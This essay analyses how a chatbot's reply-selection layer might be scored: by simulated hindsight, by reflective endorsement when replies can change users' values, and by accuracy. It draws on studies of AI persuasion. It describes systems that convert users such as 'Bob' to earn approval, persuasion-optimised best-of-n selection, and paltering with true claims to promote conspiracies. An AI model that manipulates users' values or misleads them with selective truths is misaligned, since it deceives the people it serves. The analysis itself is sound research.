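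Liang and colleagues have encouraging evidence that crude simulators can work. When Llama-2-7B served as its own world model, true utility after training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the ten times larger Llama-3.1-70B was the world model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. They also compared their simulated customer with real people in ten shopping scenarios, with thirty people in each. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulation in all ten, and the simulated purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But a majority of thirty is much easier to predict than one particular user, and the facts about a television can be listed in a table. Simulating how people engage with recommended content is closer to the harder case. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports that 48% of its simulator's errors came from chance or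 from context it had no access to, and calls the simulator a useful proxy but "not an oracle". Sampling more futures helps with chance, but it can't supply a fact the user left out, such as that the friend has never worked in a kitchen.

A hindsight rating can't reflect outcomes the user never learns about. In the shop study, people who bought nothing never found out how a purchase would have turned out, so their second rating would not have penalized a chatbot that talked them out of a good one. Liang and colleagues give a similar example. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models have them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentions only the $950 one. The customer buys it and the racks adjust, so the hindsight rating doesn't penalize the chatbot for leaving out the cheaper one. The restaurant example has the same problem,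 because a user who invested nothing may never hear that the place did well. If that ignorance raises the rating for investing nothing from 3.2 to 3.6, the discouraging reply overtakes the balanced one, by 3.43 to 3.39. In simulation, a designer can show the evaluator what would have happened under the other choices. Liang and colleagues tried this in training and called it oracle hindsight. It requires a world model that can predict those outcomes.

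How far ahead the simulation runs also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that when it stops after $N$ steps, its estimate of the difference between two ways of advising can be off by at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference, where $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. This bound approaches zero as the simulation gets longer, but it can do so slowly. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is still 88% after a simulated year.

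A company could skip simulation and fit its scorer to ratings that real users give later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried collecting such ratings with a browser extension, which asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations and asked again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Over two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, of which only 71 got a second rating. Trust fell in 32 of those and rose in 8. One participant, relying on ChatGPT, had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, until one of them pointed out that it no longer existed. The study is tiny and most of the conversations were about homework, so the drop in trust is a hint at best (its p-value, 0.045, would not be significant after correcting for the five qualities tested). The 111 conversations without a second rating are more instructive,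 because a scorer fitted to ratings collected this way learns from decisions that lead to a related email, and advice to keep quiet or stay put seldom does.

People never come to regret some false beliefs. The participant with the wrong policy had a colleague to correct them, but a user who has concluded, with the assistant's agreement, that the neighbours are spying on them will get no such correction. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had taken on false beliefs still gave thumbs-up at an above-average rate, and asking this user again in two years may well produce the same answer. An accurate simulation will predict that answer too. If the world model predicts that nothing happens, the simulated user will take this as proof of how careful the neighbours are. A more accurate simulator therefore makes the system more likely to select the reply that confirmed the suspicion.

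A designer can instead have the system predict what the user would say if they knew all the relevant facts. That is closer to what most people mean by reflection, and it handles the neighbours case if the evaluator has the facts. But the score then depends on whoever supplies the facts as well as on the user's hindsight. Facts also don't help when a reply has changed what the user cares about, because the user then judges the reply partly by values it helped to form.

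## Whose reflection counts if the reply can change the person who reflects?

Suppose the enthusiastic reply also tells the user that people who back their friends live fuller lives than people who guard their savings, and the user comes to believe it. They invest everything and the restaurant closes. Two years later they know every relevant fact and still give the advice five stars, because they now value backing friends more than keeping their savings.

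Liang and colleagues' television shoppers had a fixed requirement, so it didn't matter whether their earlier or later selves did the judging. It matters when a reply can change the user's values. If an evaluator rates simulated futures without seeing the reply, the score reflects the values the user had before reading it. If the scorer instead learns from ratings that real users give later, the score reflects the values they have afterwards.

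### A decision process in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. Their paper is theory with toy examples, and they neither trained a model nor reranked replies. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. Their dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, is the tuple

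$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

The model adds a set of cognitive states, $\Theta$, to a Markov decision process. Each $\theta$ includes everything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The transition function becomes $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call such a process normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by the standards of every $\theta$ the person could reach.

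In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob's score | +100 | −100 |

Over three steps starting with natural Bob, showing conspiracies every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if Bob scores each step as he is at that moment. Doing nothing earns 30, so a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he goes along will convert him. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because conversion would earn 0 and doing nothing 20. Over three steps, conversion earns 300 if the Bob at the end scores every step and −300 if the Bob at the start does, while doing nothing earns 30 in both cases.

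Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version for settings with two cognitive states, where the change from the first to the second is irreversible. A system that maximises moment-to-moment reward will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward available afterwards exceeds the best average available without the change.

Adding up scores from two selves assumes that the scores share a unit, and nobody has shown that they do. A critic could say that the −100 is too small, because natural Bob knows what he could become for years and should object more strongly. But influenced Bob could then raise his +100, and each could keep answering the other with a more extreme score.

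### Eight rules for choosing the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The table shows what each rule does with Bob when he starts in his natural state.

| Rule | Who scores each step | Bob | What the rule rewards or forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self of that moment | Converts him, given three steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
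| Final | The self at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Rewards any change that ends in approval |
| Initial | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Rewards acting on old wants, however outdated |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for growth beyond those selves |
| Constrained real-time | The self of that moment, if he develops as he would have anyway | Leaves him alone | Forbids all influence |
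| Myopic | The current self, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Ignores everything after the next step |
| Privileged | One self the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Rewards whatever that self wants |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | Every reachable self | Leaves him alone | Forbids what any self rates below inaction |

Most current practice is closest to the final rule. Carroll and colleagues put standard training on human comparisons there because people compare replies after reading them. People also give a thumbs-up after reading the reply, as they do a rating two years later. The later rating draws on more facts, but the person giving it may have changed more.

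The initial rule doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the measuring starts, it favours showing him conspiracies forever and pulling him back whenever he drifts out. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their other counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. By the scores he gives while he still dreams of poetry, an assistant should push him into that life and keep him there, even though he would score every step at −10 once he was living it.

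The natural-shifts rule allows for personal growth. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific score, with its neutral default, is a rule of this kind. But under the rule, helping someone become better than they would have become alone counts for nothing, and that is much of what a tutor or therapist is for. The rule also gives the wrong answer for Derek, who would have kept dreaming of poetry if left alone.

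Under the myopic rule, a selection layer scores each reply by the user's values just before that reply. It can't reward a plan whose benefit comes ten messages later. But the user's values before the tenth reply already include the effects of the first nine, so a long conversation can change someone's values a lot even if each reply looked fine by the values they held just before it.

Carroll and colleagues then apply Bob's numbers to a different story. Diana lies on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores the nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores the nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and wants to be nudged even when she will be too tired to want it. A rule that uses only the numbers must therefore either nudge Diana and convert Bob or do neither, though many people would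 want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system not to convert Bob.

The model leaves out what makes the two cases different, which is a judgement about which self to trust. Somebody has to make that judgement. The unanimous rule is meant to avoid it by giving every self a veto, but in both cases the rule permits only inaction.

### The best-informed self

Philosophers who ask what is good for a person have long considered trusting the version of that person who knows most. What is good for someone can't be defined as what they actually want. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. Defining a person's good as what they would want if fully informed doesn't quite work either. Someone going to the cinema benefits from looking up the film times, but a fully informed version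 of them wouldn't want to, since they would already know them.

Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed self as an adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes his definition of a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. A selection layer built on this ideal-adviser theory would send the reply the adviser would want this user to get.

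Connie Rosati objected that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how much this hurts them, but a person who lacks that empathy may not care what such an adviser wants. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, since appreciating either requires being a certain sort of person. Norlin answers by limiting the adviser's information to what this person is capable of knowing. The adviser then stays recognisable, but probably keeps some of the person's blind spots.

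Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. People's outlooks change, so each person has a series of ideal advisers who may disagree, and Bob's problem remains even if each Bob is better informed. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may make a person a worse judge of the next. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives might solve that, but restoring the memories could distort the adviser's judgement or drive them mad. An adviser who had known perfection might conclude that the ordinary person is better off dead. In the restaurant case, an adviser who had lived as a rich person might not see why anyone would worry about small savings.

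The best reply comes from crazy88 and the co-author, who suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade, so that no single version has to live every life. They also point out that an AI needs only a good estimate of what is valuable to someone, whereas a philosophical definition has to hold in every case. That considerably weakens Sobel's objections for a scorer choosing among four replies about a restaurant. The proposal doesn't settle which versions get to vote, though. They warn that random selection could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the simulated paths lead to madness.

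Voting is also a poor way to handle Shemmer's example of an informed self who converts to a religion. The facts permit the conversion but don't require it, and the convert now wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer's solution is to let the adviser recommend only what could in principle be justified to the person, or to someone they have good reason to trust. Shemmer thinks the resulting notion is narrower than what people mean by wellbeing. That is a serious weakness in a theory of the good, but it seems acceptable in a commercial product, because the company could then defend to the user whatever the layer steers them towards.

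A further challenge, from David Enoch, is to explain why anyone should consult an improved self at all. By analogy, if the right time were whatever a particular watch happened to show, there would be no reason to change its battery. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel, this time defending informed desires, answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what each option would be like, just as cleansing the palate between ice creams helps a taster judge each one. This answer helps a designer distinguish replies that give the user a more accurate idea of the options from replies that change the user in other ways. "Could you bear to lose it?" gives the user a better idea of what losing the savings would be like, while the line about larger lives does not.

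### Better off, as judged by themselves

The question of earlier and later selves came up in policymaking through nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) describes cases where this standard is easy to apply. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until graphic warnings on the packet put him off. Each nudge serves a wish the person already had, and they approve of it both before and after.

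The standard is hard to apply when the nudge creates the wish. Thomas doesn't know whether to have a risky operation. His doctor dwells on what he could lose by refusing, and he has the operation. If the doctor had dwelt on what he could lose by having it, he would have refused. Either way, he would be content with the advice. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, a reply to Sunstein, objects that if Thomas's judgement depends on the context, nobody can use it to decide which context to put him in. His approval may not last, either. On his way to the operating theatre, he might read a medical website that frames the choice the other way and wish he had refused.

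Sunstein concedes that the standard doesn't pick a winner in such cases and that someone must then look at welfare directly, but he maintains that it still rules out some nudges. If an employer rearranges the cafeteria so that Gretchen eats salad, and she hates it, the nudge fails the standard. This limits a system that writes persuasive text only weakly, because the text may also persuade her to like the salad.

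Choices that change a person's values are harder still. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised about such choices. His example, in Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves*, is a person who is keen to stay child-free but knows that adopting a child would change their core values. As a parent they would approve of a nudge towards adoption, but only because they had become a parent. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no unique answer here, since people might be happy either way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an earlier proposal by Pettigrew to treat present and future selves as a group and maximise value for all of them. This is a problem for a selection layer because different replies produce different future selves, so a reply could score well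 by producing future selves who favour it.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust even a contented later self. The fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that shrink to fit what is available. A lonely user who talks to an assistant every evening may, as friends stop calling, decide that they never much liked company, and then rate the warm reply highly both now and in two years. The usual objection is that plenty of adaptation is healthy, as when someone who loses their sight learns to love new things. Elster allowed that people can deliberately reshape their wants and was suspicious of adaptation that happens without the person noticing, but a rating doesn't show which of the two produced it.

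*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at the change itself. One sign that a new value is an improvement is that, from the person's own point of view, it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Diana passes this test if her tired self had forgotten how good exercise feels. But the converted Bob will also say that he has corrected an error, his trust in newspapers, so the test can't distinguish his case from Diana's until someone establishes who is right about the facts. The paper lists telling moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

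### Compromises a designer could build

A company could record a user's values before the conversation, by interview or in settings, and score the predicted outcomes of each candidate reply by that record. A reply would then gain nothing by changing what the user cares about. The company should hold only the values fixed and let the user's beliefs change. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of evaluating everything under correct beliefs instead of the person's own, which lets a reply score higher for teaching the user something.

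The drawback of judging replies by preferences recorded before the conversation is that it gives no reward for good changes either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that people will trust a system less if it misses legitimate changes in their moral preferences. Updating the record brings the original problem back, because the new record includes any changes that earlier replies caused, and a person whose preference is locked in will restate it. The company could accept updates only between conversations and after a delay, which would filter out moods but probably not slow drift.

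Another option is to require approval both before and after. Let $\bar y$ be a neutral reply and $V_\theta(y)$ the value that a user with values $\theta$ puts on the expected results of reply $y$. With $\theta_0$ for the user's values beforehand and $\theta_y$ for their values after reading $y$, the candidate passes if

$$V_{\theta_0}(y) \ge V_{\theta_0}(\bar y) \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\theta_y}(y) \ge V_{\theta_y}(\bar y).$$

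Each self compares two results on its own scale, so the layer never has to add natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's. The check on the earlier self prevents Bob's conversion, and the check on the later self prevents Derek's career in poetry.

Together they also stop Diana's trainer. Some changes of mind still pass if the earlier self judges them knowing the facts. In Sunstein's example, Jonathan liked phoning while driving until vivid warnings put him off. That change would probably pass once the earlier Jonathan knew the accident figures. Diana isn't missing a fact in the same way, so she never gets the nudge she would later be grateful for. Much also depends on the neutral reply, since a poor one is easy to beat and a good one may keep any other reply from passing.

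The third compromise is to simulate the user's reflection without letting the candidate replies steer it. A simulated user starts from the recorded values, receives the facts and the best arguments on each side from material that contains none of the candidates, and then rates the possible outcomes. Running this several times with the arguments in different orders would show whether the verdict depends on framing, as Thomas's did. This lets the user's values develop without rewarding replies that try to change them.

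As with simulated hindsight, the score still depends on whoever supplies the facts and on the model that runs the simulation. The simulated user may also come to hold values the real one never would, and the layer would then steer the real user by those values. Shemmer's condition would help if the layer used only verdicts whose reasons it could give to the user, though this would discard some good advice along with the bad.

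### The four replies again

The numbers below are invented. The user's ratings before the conversation (2.0 for investing everything, 3.5 for a tenth, 3.2 for nothing) and the chances of each choice come from the earlier hindsight example. The enthusiastic reply makes the user value backing friends, and their ratings become 4.5, 3.0 and 2.0. The discouraging reply convinces them that money and friendship should never mix, and their ratings become 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0. The other two replies don't change their values. A neutral reply leads to the same choices as the warm one.

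| Reply | Score by values before | Score by values after | Passes both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.23 | 3.23 | Yes |
| Discouraging | 3.11 | 3.50 | Yes |
| Warm | 2.93 | 2.93 | Yes, level with neutral |
| Enthusiastic | 2.69 | 3.55 | No |

A scorer that accurately predicted later ratings would rank the two one-sided replies highest, because each changes the user into someone who agrees with it. Scoring by the user's earlier values ranks the balanced reply first. The double check also ranks it first if the layer uses those earlier values to order the replies that pass.

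Suppose a second user arrives frightened about money and rates the three choices at 1.0, 2.5 and 3.8. By those ratings the discouraging reply scores 3.39 and the balanced one 2.87. The balanced reply's questions might have helped this user see that the friendship matters more to them than they had admitted, and moved them to the first user's calmer ratings, a change they would have been glad of. Selecting by the frozen record would still send them the discouraging reply. So would the double check, since both replies pass and the fearful ratings decide the order. Simulated reflection, averaged over many runs, would choose the balanced reply only if the simulated user reached the calmer ratings in more than about four out of five runs.

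None of these scores measures the attachment that the warm reply creates, because the outcomes here are only financial. A layer could detect it only if its simulated futures included how the user spends their evenings.

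## Does selecting for accuracy prevent manipulation?

Selecting for reflective endorsement always requires a guess about what some version of the user would think, and a reply can change that user. Selecting for accuracy avoids this problem. For example, the number of new restaurants that close within three years doesn't depend on how the user feels about it, so a scorer that rewards true statements gives a reply no credit for cheering the user up.

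### How a selection layer can score accuracy

A program can check the answers to some questions. If the user asks for code, the selection layer can run each candidate against tests, and if they ask for a formal proof, it can run a proof checker. A candidate scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. But people rarely worry about manipulation when they ask for code, and nobody can write a test for questions like whether to invest in a friend's restaurant.

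For ordinary prose, a layer can check claims one at a time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which the journal *Science* published in 2025, did this for 466,769 claims that AI models had made in conversation:

1. GPT-4o reads a message and lists the claims in it that someone could check.
2. A second model, which can search the web, gives each claim a score from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, with a short justification and links to its sources.
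3. A claim counts as accurate if it scores above 50.

Two professional fact-checkers judged 198 of the messages by hand. Their claim counts correlated with the software's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. That is good agreement on average, but the software's results for any one reply could still be wrong.

The researchers checked finished conversations, but a selection layer could run the same steps on candidate responses before sending one. Checking four candidates with six claims each would take 28 model calls, 24 of them with a web search.

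The designer must also decide how to combine the claim scores. Adding them up rewards replies that make many claims. Averaging them rewards replies that make one or two safe claims, and the average is undefined for a reply that makes none. Hackenburg and colleagues left conversations without claims out of their accuracy figures, but a selection layer needs a rule for replies without claims.

Calibration, the match between how sure a statement sounds and how often such statements turn out true, covers claims about the future. Suppose a reply gives a probability $p$ that the restaurant will still be open in three years, and let $o$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is $(p-o)^2$, and lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

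$$\mathbb{E}[(p-o)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. Sounding surer than the evidence allows makes the expected score worse, and so does sounding vaguer. Since $o$ doesn't exist yet when the layer has to choose, the layer must put its own estimate $\hat q$ in place of $q$ and penalise $(p-\hat q)^2$. Many replies also express confidence without a number ("go for it"), so another model has to translate the words into a probability. In *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why chatbots sound so sure of themselves, the author wants training data to reward "I don't know" and penalise unjustified confidence. A selection layer could apply the same standard without retraining the model.

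None of these scores depends on the user's reaction, and the checker doesn't have to be trained on ratings from people whom earlier replies had influenced. The scores do depend on the checking model and the sources it finds. A reply can score well by wording a shaky claim so vaguely that the first step skips it, or by repeating a mistake that many websites share. The more strongly a layer selects for high scores, the more such replies it will pick.

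### A selection layer built to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes AI persuasive, and one of the methods they tested was a selection layer. In three experiments, UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues and had 76,977 participants, though some people took part more than once. The researchers measured persuasion in points on the scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

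The scorer was GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the chat model wrote 12 candidates, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted shift. The paper calls this "post-training", but it is best-of-n selection and leaves the chat model unchanged. The headline result, that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, therefore appears to be about selection. In the July 2025 preprint, selection raised the persuasive effect of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Fine-tuning the open models on roughly 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

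For the open models, selection added an average of 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.63 to a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because their candidates were too alike to give the scorer much choice.

Of eight prompting strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

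Hackenburg and colleagues explain much of this by the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that all the experimental conditions produced, and 75% among the commercial models.

The methods that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate.

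| What changed | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the selection layer (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, within the margin of error | +4.89 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make things up | −0.73, within the margin of error | −2.51 |

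Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and selection moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. In those conversations the AI made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conversations it averaged 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The preprint gives slightly different figures for the most persuasive conversations (26.5 points and 22.1 claims, for instance), but the conclusions are the same.

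### How much influence a truth filter would leave

An accuracy score would have worked against both the selection layer and the most persuasive prompt, so it would remove some influence. But the bottom row of the table suggests it wouldn't remove much. Telling a model to make things up produced more falsehoods but didn't make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no positive effect on persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims, so the falsehoods look like a by-product of making many claims.

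Nearly seven of the 22.5 claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate. By a rough calculation at 0.30 points per claim, a filter that removed them without replacing them would reduce the persuasive effect by about 2 points out of 15.9 in those conversations, and by less than a third of a point out of 9.4 in an average one. If the model replaced the false claims with true ones, the filter might not reduce the effect at all.

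The selection layer added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. By the same slope, that should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 points, but persuasion rose by 2.32. The slope comes from comparing prompts and may not carry over to selection. If it does, most of the increase came from something other than the number of claims, probably which facts a reply used and how it presented them, which a claim checker wouldn't catch.

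Newer models make the problem clearer because they make fewer mistakes. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same fact-supplying prompt for conversations with 1,500 UK adults. The same claim-checking procedure rated 95.7% of its claims accurate, yet support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who got no warning. This number isn't comparable with the earlier ones, since the researchers picked 60 issues on which people had proved easy to persuade and measured the change without a control conversation. But it shows that a chatbot can shift people's views substantially while making few false claims.

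Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also told one group beforehand that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion without telling them. This group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points. Labelling the chatbot as AI made no difference. If influence is acceptable when it would persist after the user learned the other relevant facts, then about half of this influence was unacceptable, because it disappeared when people knew just one of those facts, although nearly every claim the chatbot made was true. That may overstate the problem, because a warning can also make people distrust good information.

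Users can't be relied on to do the filtering themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models with the same kind of prompt out-persuaded elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2$ of 0.89 against 0.75). Listeners' sense that a speaker had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that speaker's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). When the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of a human typist, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

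Truth has some persuasive advantage. Across the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models that disagreed with a participant persuaded them in 81% of cases when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing against it. In participants' last round, the figures were 81% and 78%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a truth filter. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a GPT-4o model instructed to argue for or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. When arguing for a theory, the model raised belief by 11.9 points with ordinary instructions and by 4.6 points when also told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The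 added instruction barely changed how well it talked people out of a theory.

Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory truthfully but didn't. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it retained 64% of the original effect.

The truth instruction was a prompt, and selecting among replies would probably achieve less. Without that instruction, GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy in 97% of conversations. If each candidate reply independently has the same 97% chance of arguing for it, at least one of four candidates would decline only about 11% of the time. An accuracy scorer would usually have to pick the most truthful of four replies that all argue for the conspiracy.

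### Misleading with true statements

Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Even there, the model arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by 11.5 points under ordinary instructions and 5.1 under the truth instruction. It picked out suggestive facts and left out their context, or combined true claims to imply something false, which is usually called paltering. The researchers distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and warn that fact-checkers can't flag claims that are technically accurate.

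A perfect claim checker would give full marks to many different replies to the restaurant question. If ten true facts bear on it, a reply can use any of 1,023 combinations of them, before counting different orders. "Your friend has cooked for ten years, though many new restaurants fail" leaves a different impression from the same two facts in reverse order. A reply can report that six in ten restaurants are still open after three years or that four in ten have closed. It can also spend a paragraph on rent and half a sentence on the friend's experience.

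If the company breaks ties between accurate replies with its old thumbs-up scorer, the layer will send the one users find most pleasing, even if it misleads them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, became more frequent and more harmful after models were trained on human feedback, so a model trained that way will often produce such replies. The experiments compared trained models and didn't test reranking, but a layer that only checks whether claims are true would let these replies through.

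### Scoring the claims or the user's beliefs

Of the four replies about the restaurant, the enthusiastic and warm ones make no claims that can be checked. The balanced and discouraging ones make only true claims, so both score 100% for accuracy. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore ties the discouraging reply, which is one-sided, with the balanced one. The designer has to decide where to rank the two replies without claims.

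Checking errors could even put the discouraging reply ahead, because the balanced reply tells the user more and so has more claims that could be wrongly rejected. Suppose the balanced reply makes six true claims and the discouraging one four, and the checker wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time. If every claim must pass, the discouraging reply survives 81% of the time and the balanced one 74%.

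A designer could try to catch omissions by scoring coverage. A model lists the facts that matter to the question before seeing any candidate reply, and each reply earns credit for the share it mentions. The balanced reply would then beat the discouraging one. But someone still has to decide which facts matter, and the score doesn't affect order or emphasis. It also rewards long, dense replies, and Hackenburg and colleagues found density most persuasive. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

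The alternative is to score what the user believes after reading. Let $b_j(y)$ be the probability that the user would give to statement $j$ after reading reply $y$, and let $\hat q_j$ be the best estimate from the evidence. The score is

$$B(y) = -\sum_j \left(b_j(y) - \hat q_j\right)^2 .$$

This covers omission, order and emphasis because it measures their combined result. It also gives credit only for moving the user towards the evidence, not for pleasing them.

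This invented example has one statement, that the restaurant will still be open in three years, and the best estimate of its probability is 55%. One user starts out hopeful, at 70%, and another nearly certain, at 95%.

| Reply | Checkable claims | Share accurate | Hopeful user's belief afterwards | Nearly certain user's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 100% | 57% | 80% |
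| Discouraging | 4 | 100% | 30% | 58% |
| Warm | 0 | none to score | 70% | 95% |
| Enthusiastic | 0 | none to score | 85% | 97% |

For the hopeful user, belief scoring ranks the balanced reply first, followed by the warm, the discouraging and the enthusiastic ones. This separates the two true replies and ranks saying nothing above a one-sided case that takes the user from too hopeful to too gloomy. For the nearly certain user, the discouraging reply comes first because its slant cancels the user's own. A reply with invented horror stories could score just as well. Requiring every claim to be true would exclude the horror stories but not the discouraging reply. It would help to score the user's beliefs on more statements, such as whether experienced cooks fail less often or whether a loan would limit the loss, since the discouraging reply leaves the user wrong about those. The designer would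 then have to choose the statements, much as with coverage.

Scoring beliefs would again require predicting how a reply affects the user's mind. The company could ask users for their own estimate before and after some replies and fit a predictor to the answers, which would be easier than simulating two years of a restaurant's life. But this predictor would do nearly the same thing as Hackenburg and colleagues' scorer, which estimated how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. Their scorer was used to move participants toward whichever side of an issue they had been assigned, and this one would be used to move users toward $\hat q$. An over-optimistic $\hat q$ would therefore do the same harm as the over-optimistic world model. A claim checker with the same mistake would let some false claims through, but it wouldn't search for the most convincing way to put them.

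### Where accuracy gives no ranking

Many questions have no correct answer to score against. Participants in the *Levers* experiments rated their support for policies. A fact-checker could grade the claims on either side, such as what a policy costs, but not how much a person ought to support the policy or the 10-point shift that the claims produced. A belief score could cover only the costs, but a reply that teaches accurate costs and nothing about benefits will still shift people's support.

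Selecting for accuracy also can't determine which advice is better under uncertainty. Two replies can both give a friend's restaurant a 55% chance of success, while one suggests investing a tenth of the user's savings and the other suggests investing nothing. They are equally accurate and well calibrated. Which advice is better depends on how much the user would mind losing the money and how much they value helping the friend. The outcome wouldn't settle it either, because good advice is sometimes followed by bad luck.

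Selecting for accuracy can favor the wrong reply when someone needs comfort. For example, someone whose father has just died might ask whether they should have visited more often. A reply that acknowledges their grief may contain no checkable claims, while one that cites research on loneliness in old age may contain five true ones, so a scorer that rewards true claims would select the research.

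## Can long-run wellbeing serve as a selection target?

For the user grieving a father, how they are doing six months later matters more than the number of true claims in a reply. A selection layer aimed at long-run wellbeing would send the reply after which the user's life goes best, measured weeks or years later. This target applies to conversations about grief, money and quarrels, and a charming reply with bad consequences should no longer have an advantage once those consequences appear.

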